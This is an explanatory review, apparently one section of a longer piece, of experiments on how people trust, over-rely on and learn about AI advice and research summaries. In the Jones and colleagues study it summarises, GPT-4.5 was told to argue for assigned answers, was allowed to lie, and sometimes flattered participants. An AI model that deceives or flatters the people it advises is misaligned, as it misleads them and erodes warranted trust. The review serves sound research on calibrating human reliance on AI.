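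Three of the experiments also tested payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. In the first experiment to remind participants of these rules with every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time, up from 2% without payment. They got about 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average. People without AI declined 41% of the time and lost about half a cent per question.

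The advice misled participants even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like an overview above search results. Without payment, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, and the share they got right fell from 27% to 7%.

These experiments can't show whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, because the AI gave almost no right answers. It was also not unreasonable for participants to trust the AI at first, if most of their past experience with chatbots had been good. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" responses as much. With such an AI, answering more questions would often be the better choice.

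According to The National, participants in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), a study from Georgetown University and the University of Washington, watched an animated video of an accident between a car and a pedestrian. Of those who then read an accurate summary of the video, 83.6% later answered correctly about what had happened, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

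Seeing the accident did not protect people from a wrong account of it. However, The National gives neither the number of participants nor a result for people who read no summary, so it is unclear how much of the 39-point gap comes from misleading summaries doing harm and how much from accurate ones helping. MIT Media Lab reports a similar finding from earlier work, in which people formed more false memories when a chatbot slipped misinformation into a conversation than when misinformation appeared in ordinary text.

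Similarly, a researcher who read a paper last year and reads an AI summary of it today may misremember the paper instead of noticing a mistake in the summary. Unlike a witness to an accident, though, the researcher can go back to the paper.

### What a reader of a research summary would need to know

Whether these results carry over to research summaries depends on what it takes to notice the error.

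| What would reveal the error | Where participants needed it | Similar error in a research summary |
|---|---|---|
| Working through the problem | Puzzles | Percentages that don't add up, or a conclusion that doesn't follow |
| Knowledge of the subject | Exam and trivia questions | A claim that contradicts well-known findings |
| Memory of the original | Film details, accident video | A wrong detail about a paper the reader has already read |
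| The source itself | None of these experiments | An unsupported citation, an overstated conclusion or an omission |

The puzzles are the easiest case, because everything a participant needed was on the screen. People still followed most of the wrong answers when they had no special reason to check, so they are unlikely to routinely catch errors that take more work to find. The improvement with payment and feedback may not carry over to research claims. A participant can find the mistake in a puzzle by thinking harder, but a reader told that "the trial found a 20% reduction" would have to open the paper to learn that it found 12%.

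Knowing the subject helps readers spot some errors. A doctor would probably notice the dangerous advice on blood tests in Google's overview, but a patient probably wouldn't. Like the patient, the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments didn't know the subject well. Neither do many people who use research summaries, since people are more likely to need a summary of an unfamiliar subject. The experiments therefore tell us more about how newcomers read than about how specialists do. The readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study were specialists, but the material they read contained no errors.

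Even specialists can't recognise every error from the text alone. They may know what the main studies in their field found, but not the sample size or exact wording of a paper they haven't read. Most citation failures in the audits of search overviews and deep research reports are of this kind.

Readers of real summaries may do better than these participants did, because they can open links, often care more about the answer than someone earning a few cents, and face fewer errors than participants in experiments where the AI was wrong half the time or nearly always. But rare errors may be harder to catch, because a reader who has seen twenty correct claims in a row has less reason to check the next one. Steyvers and colleagues also asked for a judgement on every answer, which probably made participants read more carefully than someone skimming a report with a hundred claims.

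If readers of summaries can tell right claims from wrong ones about as well as Steyvers and colleagues' participants could, reading critically without checking does little to reduce false beliefs. Suppose one claim in ten is wrong and a reader accepts 94% of the right claims. With a discrimination of 18 points, the reader also accepts 76% of the wrong ones. About 8% of the claims the reader accepts are then false, compared with 10% for someone who believes the whole summary.

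## Five conversations with an assistant that may always be wrong

Readers who miss most individual errors might still learn from repeated use that a system makes a lot of them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this by giving people an AI assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. They then measured how much people relied on the assistant in their fifth conversation with it. Real systems rarely differ this much in accuracy, so if people can learn how reliable an assistant is just by talking to it, the learning should be easy to see here.

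Some participants also received ground-truth feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after making their decision. Others did not see the correct answers until the experiment was over. During the conversations, they were like someone reading a research summary, who usually has no answer key to check it against.

### How the experiments worked

The first experiment had 123 participants, all psychology students at one US university.

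1. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% (a pure guess) to 100%. Many of the correct answers were counterintuitive. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, the jar is half full on day 9, not day 5. On average, participants got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.
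2. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked the two questions that the participant had answered most confidently and correctly, and the two that they had answered most confidently and incorrectly.
3. The participant discussed each question in a chat window with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since retired. Hidden instructions told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. The participants' own instructions warned them that the advisor might not always be correct and told them to think critically.
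4. After each conversation, which took 1.2 minutes on average, the participant answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.
5. For the fifth conversation, the researchers picked a question that the participant had been very unsure about, and the assistant always argued against the participant's answer. The measure of reliance was how often participants switched to the assistant's answer.

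The always-right assistant agreed with participants on the two early questions they got right and disagreed on the two they got wrong. The always-wrong assistant did the reverse. Every assistant therefore agreed with the participant twice, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it shared their view. On the fifth question, the assistant was right for about half of the participants, regardless of its record.

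People who are unsure of an answer may change it for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of this as (1 − c) / 2, where c is the participant's confidence as a fraction. Someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone certain would never switch. Average confidence on the fifth question was 21%, so about 40% of participants would have switched by chance.

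### What feedback changed

With feedback, 95% of participants switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. They had clearly learned something from the corrections. But 61% is still well above the chance rate, so many in that last group followed an assistant they had just seen get all four earlier questions wrong.

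The learning also shows up during the first four conversations. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with participants, they switched 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. With the always-right assistant, the rate rose from 80% to 95%. The rate for the always-wrong assistant went back up to 61% on the fifth question, probably because participants were close to guessing on it rather than because they trusted the assistant again. They had been very confident about the earlier questions.

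Feedback changed how much participants trusted the assistant overall, but apparently not how well they judged its individual claims. Across the three groups, they accepted 82% of the false answers to the fifth question and 76% of the true ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If anything, a record of always being wrong weakened the effect of true answers more than that of false ones, but the groups were small and this appeared on only one of the two measures. Participants discounted the assistant's answers whether they were true or false, which made sense when it had never been right.

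The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students and no feedback. 90% of participants switched if the assistant had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues had predicted that participants would notice some signs of unreliability on their own, such as contradictions or manipulative pressure, but four wrong answers in a row made no visible difference. With groups of this size, the true gap between the always-right and always-wrong assistants could be as large as about 14 points, but a gap like the 34 points in the first experiment is very unlikely.

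Participants were less likely to accept the assistant's answer when it was wrong. In the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched 83% of the time with the always-right assistant and 53% of the time with the always-wrong one. They seem to have been reacting to each argument rather than to the assistant's record, because the gap was already there in the first conversation (88% compared with 54%) and did not grow.

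Participants rejected nearly half of the false answers that contradicted their own, but in the fifth conversation they relied on the assistant as much as if it had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. This is understandable, because participants with the always-right assistant also disagreed with it twice. Without feedback, it can be hard to tell whether the assistant or the participant is wrong.

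### Talking people out of correct answers

The first two experiments ran at different times with different students, and both ended with a question on which people are easy to sway. The third experiment addressed both problems by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not, and by using as its fifth question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was over-reliance.

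About half of the students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The hint was labelled as coming from an AI assistant and gave an answer without reasons.

| What students saw | Feedback | Switched after an always-right record | Switched after an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
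| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, the assistant's record again made a large difference, with students 46 points more likely to switch if they had talked to the always-right assistant. Without feedback, students who had talked to the always-wrong assistant were 10 points more likely to switch, but this gap could be due to chance. The groups were small enough that the always-right assistant could have had a true advantage of about 10 points without feedback, but not plausibly one as large as 46.

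The table also shows a drawback of feedback that Jones and colleagues don't emphasise. After conversations with the always-right assistant, 67% of the students who had received feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. Feedback reduced over-reliance on the bad assistant by 27 percentage points but increased it on the good one by 29, so average over-reliance across the two was about the same with or without feedback.

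The feedback may still have been useful. Students who had seen the assistant proved right four times, including twice when they had been confident that it was wrong, had good reason to defer to it a fifth time, which happened to be when it made its first error. A reader who confirms that a summary tool is usually right will face the same problem. Their trust will match its reliability better, but they will probably accept more of its rare errors.

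Conversations were much more persuasive than hints overall (42% compared with 17%), but a good record made both more persuasive. The gap between good and bad records was 46 percentage points for conversations and 19 for hints. Jones and colleagues compared these effects in odds, which allow for the hints' lower starting point, and found no significant difference. People may therefore learn from feedback whether an assistant's answers are a good or bad guide, without needing to build rapport with it.

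Without feedback, students could partly tell true answers from false ones in conversations, but not with hints. On the first four questions, students in conversations switched to 81% of the true answers and 48% of the false ones. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. The hints lacked both reasons and a chance to ask questions, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered. A search overview usually gives some explanation but doesn't let users ask questions, so it falls somewhere in between.

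### Human advisors

The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisors. Jones and colleagues recruited US adults online and kept 386 in the analysis. Some acted as advisors and argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. The others talked to either a human advisor or GPT-5, without being told which. They all received feedback on their decisions, and their advisors were right either always or half the time.

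Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and with the human advisor's answer 65% of the time. On the last question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. If the AI had always been right before, 90% of participants switched to its answer, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI that had been right half the time was therefore about as persuasive as a human advisor who had always been right.

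Participants did notice how often the human advisors were right. Asked how often an always-right advisor had said something incorrect, from 1 (rarely) to 7 (very often), they gave humans 2.8 and the AI 2.4. Yet they rated their willingness to follow such an advisor's advice in a real situation at 4.3 for humans and 5.4 for the AI.

One likely reason is that human advisors argued badly even for correct answers. When assigned a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One false claim was that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Their messages were also about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Another possibility is that people expect machines to be more consistent than humans, so they treat an AI's past performance as a better guide to its next answer than a person's.

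It was also easier to tell when human advisors were defending a false answer. On the last question, they succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The experiment was too small to confirm that the gap between true and false answers is wider for humans. If it is, the habits people have developed for judging each other's arguments will work less well on AI-written text. The reason may be that people struggle to argue for something they believe is false, since the human advisors did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had earlier rejected themselves.

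### Why the percentages differ so much

In the first experiment, 61% of participants followed the always-wrong assistant on the last question, compared with 21% in the third. Both groups received feedback, and the difference is mainly due to the choice of the last question.

| Experiment | Last question | Average confidence in own answer | Assistant's answer | Switched after an always-right record |
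|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was very unsure about | 21% | Right half the time | 95% |
| 2 | One the participant was very unsure about | 23% | Right half the time | 90% (no feedback) |
| 3 | The participant's most confident correct answer | 95% | Always wrong | 67% (38% without feedback) |
| 4 | One of the participant's most confident answers, right or wrong | 90% | Right half the time | 90% |

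In all four experiments, people were harder to persuade when they had been more confident in their own answer. But confidence alone can't explain why so many more switched in the fourth experiment than in the third. People were also easier to persuade when their own answer was wrong. When Jones and colleagues combined the experiments, they estimated that an AI advisor would persuade 60% of people who were 90% confident in a correct answer and 77% of people who were 90% confident in a wrong one. The fourth experiment also used a different model and older participants, so it isn't strictly comparable with the third.

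At 50% confidence, the same analysis gives a difference of about one point between true and false answers. People could therefore tell good advice from bad only when they already had a firm view, which newcomers to a subject often lack. Even a firm view was unreliable on these questions, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

None of these percentages is a good estimate of how often people adopt errors from AI in general. The comparisons between groups who answered the same type of last question are much more informative.

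### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues expected people to be wary of the assistant at first and to rely on it more once it had proved reliable, but they conclude that trust starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In the second experiment, reliance did not rise over the first four conversations. In the fifth, participants who had received no feedback relied on the assistant about as much as participants in the first experiment had after four confirmed successes. In the fourth experiment, when the AI disagreed with participants in the first conversation, they switched to its answer 83% of the time. After the AI had been right every time, they switched 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase.

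The first-conversation figure in that comparison is somewhat inflated because most of the AI's answers in those conversations were true, compared with only half on the last question. Jones and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, using first conversations with the half-right AI, for which they had assigned true and false answers at random. In this comparison, a good record raised switching from 74% to 90%. The difference was only just significant, and it weakened when they used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the answers were true.

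The third experiment fits less well with the idea that people only lose trust. Students with the always-right assistant switched far more often with feedback than without it, whereas the rates should have been about equal if confirmed successes added nothing. Perhaps a good record adds little when people are already inclined to follow the advice, such as when they are nearly guessing, and adds more when the advice contradicts a strong belief. If so, people would still start out trusting an unfamiliar system too much, but a run of confirmed answers could make them trust it even more.

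### Awareness that didn't change behaviour

After the last conversation, participants rated the assistant. In the first experiment, those who had received feedback knew that the always-wrong assistant was bad. They rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right assistant. Yet 61% of them had followed its advice in that last conversation. Lee and See described this gap between trust in automation and reliance on it. Here, participants' ratings reflected the assistant's quality more accurately than their behaviour did. Following the assistant may still have seemed sensible to participants who had no better idea of the answer.

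Participants without feedback also seemed to notice some difference between the assistants. In the second experiment, they rated how often the assistant had been wrong on the same scale from 1 (rarely) to 7 (very often). They gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and both of the others 4.0. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may have had an awareness too weak to affect their behaviour, or may have based their ratings on how often they had followed the advice.

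A rating of 4.0 is weak evidence of awareness, though. The rating slider started at 4, and participants only had to move it once before continuing, so an average of 4.0 may mean that many of them didn't know how often the assistant was wrong. The rating is also far too low for an assistant that had been wrong in all of the first four conversations. Participants may have recognised the good assistant as good without recognising the bad one as bad. Being asked how often the assistant was wrong might also have raised doubts they hadn't had while talking to it.

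In the third experiment, students without feedback gave similar estimates of how often the two assistants had been wrong, but they rated the always-wrong assistant as less persuasive and more likely to have been told to mislead them. So students noticed some of the difference between good and bad advice, but this didn't consistently affect their estimates of error rates, and it didn't make them rely less on the bad assistant.

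### Earlier studies in which people learned without feedback

In two earlier studies, people did learn which advisors were better without ever seeing the correct answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how people use advice and how advisors gain and lose a reputation. According to Jones and colleagues, participants guessed the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US Constitution, and received an advisor's best guess and a range.

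These answers give several clues about how much an advisor knows. A range from 1100 to 2020 suggests that the advisor has no idea. A guess of 1450 for the Constitution is absurd to anyone who knows roughly when the United States was founded, while a guess of 1778 may fit what a participant half remembers. An advisor who picks one of two plausible answers reveals much less, and an AI can add an explanation that makes even a poor answer sound reasonable. Research summaries have features of both tasks. They contain dates and quantities that may look wrong to a reader with some background, but the text around them is fluent.

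Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisors' reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain. This fits what Jones and colleagues found in some of their experiments. But Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants gave advice less weight than their own opinions, whereas most of Jones and colleagues' participants readily abandoned their own answers for an AI's.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) used a much simpler task. Two boxes of dots flashed on a screen for 160 milliseconds, and 46 participants judged which box had more dots. They then heard advice from one of four virtual advisors and could change their answer. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. The more accurate advisors had more influence, even among the 23 participants who received no feedback on individual answers. The experiment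 was too small to rule out that feedback helps, but it shows that people can learn something about advisors' accuracy without it.

Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If someone is sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, the advisor is probably wrong. Even simple agreement carries some information. If a person is right with probability a and an advisor is independently right with probability b, then on a two-choice question

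agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Participants in the dot task were right about 70% of the time, so they would agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of trials and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%. The difference is small, but they received advice from each advisor about 100 times, and the difference would be clearer if they gave more weight to the answers they were sure of.

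The same formula shows why this method could not work in Jones and colleagues' experiments. They chose the first four questions so that each participant had been wrong on exactly half of them. With a = 0.5, the agreement rate is 50% for any value of b, so an advisor who is always right agrees with the participant as often as one who is always wrong. Participants could not use their confidence to tell the two apart either, because they had been very confident about both their right and their wrong answers.

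Jones and colleagues give this as one reason for the different results, although they describe the signal as the advisor's confidence, while Pescetelli and Yeung mean the participant's. Another reason is probably the number of encounters, since four conversations are far fewer than 100 pieces of advice.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues therefore show only that people didn't learn from the quality of an AI's arguments alone over a few conversations, when their own beliefs were no guide. People might still learn without feedback in other conditions. A specialist whose confident beliefs are mostly right could learn more from using a summary tool in their own field, but someone new to the subject has little to learn from because they have no answer of their own to compare with the tool's.

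Learning from agreement also has a serious weakness, because it can make an advisor who shares people's mistakes seem better than one who could correct them. Pescetelli and Yeung showed this in a second experiment with another 46 people, in which they varied the advisors' accuracy separately from how often they agreed with the participant. Without feedback, participants' ratings of the advisors' competence followed agreement, not accuracy. Accuracy had some effect on how much the advice influenced them, but agreement had a larger one.

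AI summaries may often repeat misconceptions their readers already hold, because models learn from text that contains popular misconceptions. These readers may then trust the tool more because the summary matches their beliefs. Even in the feedback group, participants rated agreeable advisors as more competent than equally accurate ones who agreed with them less often.

### How far this applies to research summaries

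The finding that people don't learn without feedback comes from students at one university, who earned nothing for correct answers. In the experiment with a broader group of adults, everyone who made decisions received feedback. People might pay more attention if something depended on the answer, as Shaw and Nave's participants seem to have done when they received both money and feedback.

Knowing more about a subject might help less than one would expect. Students who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly were more often right at the start but were no harder to persuade. Students who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. But only 3% of the expertise ratings were at the advanced level, so we can't conclude much from the study about specialists.

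GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade people, which is a more obvious difference from ordinary use. When it complimented their reasoning, they were more likely to end up agreeing. The compliments may not have caused this, since the model could have been praising people who had already begun to agree. GPT-5 flattered people far less often in the fourth experiment and was still very persuasive.

Persuasion also can't fully explain the lack of learning. In the third experiment, students who saw one-line hints without feedback relied on the always-wrong assistant almost as much as on the always-right one, although the hints made no arguments. Defending false answers also produced some signs that the assistant was unreliable. Its arguments for them contained false statements 94% of the time, and it conceded in 8% of these conversations. By contrast, an honest summary that misreports a study may contain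 a single wrong number and no other sign of error.

Jones and colleagues tested assistants that had been right always, half the time or never. The accuracy of real systems is much less extreme, so the results don't show how people respond to an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. But if participants who couldn't use their own knowledge missed the difference between 0% and 100% accuracy, readers in the same position are unlikely to notice the much smaller changes that come with a model update. Months of use would give people more chances to learn than five conversations in one session, provided they find out which answers were wrong.

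The biggest difference is that participants had no sources to consult. Jones and colleagues told them not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so. Someone reading a research summary can get feedback by opening a cited paper, but this takes effort, and the paper may not settle the matter as clearly as the experiment did.

How much feedback people get in everyday use also depends on the question. Someone who asks a chatbot when a shop closes will find out the same day whether the answer was right, while someone who asks what a clinical trial found may never find out. Trust built on the first type of question could carry over to the second. If it does, people may rely heavily on AI research summaries because the same system answered easier questions correctly, much as students in the third experiment abandoned correct answers in favor of those from an assistant that had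 been right four times before.

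## What people conclude from the errors they see

With feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned to rely less on a bad assistant, but they didn't get better at judging its individual claims. Someone who has seen an AI system make a mistake still has to decide what the mistake implies about the system's other answers. They might treat it as bad luck, discount everything the system produces, or discount only its answers to similar questions.

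### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Older research suggested that people overreact to algorithms' errors, a tendency that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named algorithm aversion. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that people stop using simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and judge the tools more harshly than human advisors. Abandoning a tool is a mistake if it is still better than the alternative. For example, a reader who replaces a summary tool that is wrong 10% of the time with a memory that is wrong 20% of the time ends up with more false beliefs.

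Logg and colleagues (2019) described the opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. The two findings are compatible because people can favour an algorithm at first and abandon it once they see it fail. Jones and colleagues' participants, who trusted the AI from the start and lost trust through feedback, fit this account fairly well. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that reliance also depends on whether a task seems objective or subjective, whether people can override the algorithm's result, and whether the algorithm's description makes it sound like a novice or an expert.

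Most of this research used tools that gave a number or a choice between fixed options. Generated text and images can contain many more kinds of errors, and the user's prompt may contribute to them.

### One, three or five errors in ten

Anthis and colleagues tested how people respond to errors in AI-generated diagrams, such as flowcharts for planning a project, in a preregistered experiment with 577 US adults. In the first phase, participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from someone else's prompts and earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. Participants then saw a summary of its results, so they almost certainly noticed the errors.

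In the second phase, participants could pay to use the tool with their own prompts, and won 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. For each attempt, they bid the most they would pay, and the computer then drew a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid the price and made the attempt. The best strategy under this rule is to bid exactly what the attempt is worth, so someone who thinks only about average winnings and expects a 70% chance of success should bid 35 cents.

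| Errors seen in ten attempts | Value of an attempt at the same success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

More errors reduced bids, but by much less than the tool's record would justify if it were the only evidence. Between one error and five, the value of an attempt fell by 20 cents, while the average bid fell by 6, from 27 cents to 21. This may be because ten attempts are a small sample, and people who have used other AI tools have reason not to rely on it completely. Participants may have bid low because they doubted their own prompts or disliked writing them, but this does not easily explain the small drop. If they expected their prompts to succeed only 60% as often as the ones they had seen, the right bid would be 27 cents after one error but 15 after five.

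After a first error, people in the experiment kept responding to further errors, but only weakly. This doesn't refute algorithm aversion. No group used an error-free tool, so the experiment can't show how much the first error reduced trust.

### Errors on easy tasks

Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. It failed on the simplest ones for half of the participants and on the most complex ones for the others. AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern known as the "jagged frontier". A person who can't draw three boxes in a row probably can't draw a complicated chart either, but an AI system that fails at the boxes may still be able to draw the chart.

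The researchers expected easy errors to reduce bids more than hard ones, because easy errors are more surprising and make the tool seem less predictable. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.161). The true difference could still be about 3 cents, as large as the effect of seeing three errors instead of one.

Readers of AI-generated research summaries often have to guess where the tool will fail. If they assume that tasks harder for people are also harder for the AI, they may guess wrong. Suppose a summary explains a difficult statistical method correctly but gets the number of patients wrong. A reader who judges the tool as they would a person might conclude that it is careless and doubt the explanation too. Another reader might see the good explanation first and assume that anything as simple as a patient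 count must be right.

Participants may have made this mistake even though the average bids were similar. The second phase had two easy diagrams, two hard ones and four in between. A participant who had learned where the tool failed would bid less on the diagrams it was bad at and more on the others, and could end up with the same average whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks. Someone who ignored the pattern and bid the same amount on every diagram could too. The main tests compared average bids, so they can't show whether participants discounted the tool only where it failed or everywhere.

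Some results also suggested that easy errors did more damage. Participants' ratings of AI's expected usefulness fell more after easy errors than after hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while others didn't. Perhaps people who follow AI have already heard that it can fail at simple things.

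Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found stronger evidence that people judge AI by how hard its tasks are for humans. In their lab experiments, participants treated failures on tasks that people find easy, and successes on tasks that people find hard, as highly informative about an AI's overall performance. This distorted their beliefs and could lead them to use AI when they shouldn't, or avoid it when it would have helped. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, potential users lost more trust after answers that were less like a person's, even though these answers were no more informative about the AI's quality.

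These results may not conflict with the diagram experiment. Dreyfuss and Raux found distorted beliefs, and easy errors in the diagram experiment also affected what people said they expected from AI more clearly than what they paid for it.

### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied the same problem using questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed LLM would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

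For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They saw no reason why an answer about a TV sitcom should affect their view of the model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when they would. The small model predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Its predictions also reflected the questions' difficulty. A right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong one was more likely to.

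People therefore generalise selectively, which helps only if the AI's errors follow the pattern they expect. Vafa and colleagues give several examples where the errors didn't. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly worked out how much of their extra income people would spend, and participants who saw this became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked which positions players had swapped in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

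To measure how much such mistakes matter, Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 scored best when false confidence and needless doubt counted equally. It scored worst when doubting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as trusting a right one, as it might for someone who would use the model only if they were 99% sure it was right. The researchers conclude that more capable models can make people overconfident.

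That ranking is weak evidence, because the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The level of the scores is more worrying. Wrong answers are weighted so heavily that the score almost equals people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. For all eight models, people would have given these questions about a 60% chance of a right answer. The models are now old, and the beliefs were predictions based on seeing a single earlier answer. But a reader who checks one claim in a summary and then decides whether to believe the next is in much the same position.

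### Betting after confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether trust recovers after an AI has been confidently wrong. The 297 participants each saw about 60 questions with an answer and a confidence percentage from a simulated AI. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and immediately found out whether they had won. The questions were about invented facts or left out key information, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

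The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and it was generally more confident when right (45% to 85%) than when wrong (20% to 55%). In the main test, one group saw only answers that followed this pattern. A second group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more that followed the normal pattern. The first group bet an average of 7 cents, and the second bet 5 cents.

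Other groups saw between one and nine confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet soon afterwards | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

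A single confident error had no clear effect. After five, bets were still about a fifth lower at the end of the session, but people in that group were almost as good at judging the answers as those who had seen no confident errors. This looks like uniform discounting, because they could tell right answers from wrong ones but bet less on their judgement. The pattern is less clear in the other groups, where judgements also remained somewhat worse. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so the variation between rows may be mostly chance.

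Some of this lasting caution was reasonable. Over the whole session, a participant in the five-error group saw about 14 right answers and five wrong ones that the AI gave with more than 70% confidence. Answers at that confidence level were therefore right only about three quarters of the time, compared with every time in the group without confident errors. Participants also had no way of knowing that the fault had been fixed.

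Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested the reverse fault, in which the AI was right but reported only 10% to 40% confidence. This reduced bets much less than confident wrong answers did, although it was just as misleading about whether to accept an answer.

In another test, the AI answered both trivia and maths questions but was confidently wrong on only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over to questions where the AI's confidence was as reliable as before. If readers of research summaries react in the same way, finding a wrong date will make them trust other dates less, and unrelated claims somewhat less too.

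These are early results from a simulated system, and the experiment took less than seven minutes on average. "Slow recovery" means that trust didn't return within a few dozen questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses, as with a search engine, might weaken the reaction.

### Newer tests of how trust changes

More recent experiments in *Learning to Trust* (2026) help to explain this reaction, although they don't repeat the same test of recovery. Participants received feedback on AIs whose stated confidence was too high, too low or otherwise misleading, and they learned most from the outcomes that best revealed the fault. These were confident errors when the AI was overconfident, while an underconfident AI's correct answers raised trust more than its errors lowered it. Reacting strongly to confident errors may therefore be a sensible way to learn.

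In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), trust depended on how serious an error was and when it came, as well as on accuracy. The 364 participants reviewed 14 images with an AI that wrongly flagged at most one harmless image as a threat or as harmful to children. The researchers warn that a company could raise trust by ending sessions with correct outputs. If so, an early mistake may do less lasting damage than the betting experiment suggests, though participants rated their trust only once, at the end.

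Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people's reactions with a mathematical benchmark. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. After every trial they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right in future. The benchmark treats a person's initial belief as if it came from a number of earlier observations:

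new belief = (S × initial belief + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

S is the number of observations the initial belief is worth. If someone starts 80% confident and S is 10, one error should reduce their confidence to 8/11, or about 73%, and one success should raise it to 9/11, or about 82%. On average, participants adjusted their confidence in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have by this benchmark.

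*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data behind that average and found that 67% of the reported beliefs didn't change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved by about as much as the benchmark on average. In the example above, a success justifies moving the slider by less than two percentage points, which many people wouldn't bother to do, so an unchanged report doesn't mean that the person ignored the evidence. Looking only at the beliefs that changed makes people seem more responsive than they are. Beliefs were more likely to change after surprising outcomes, so someone who trusts a tool is more likely to react to an error than to another success.

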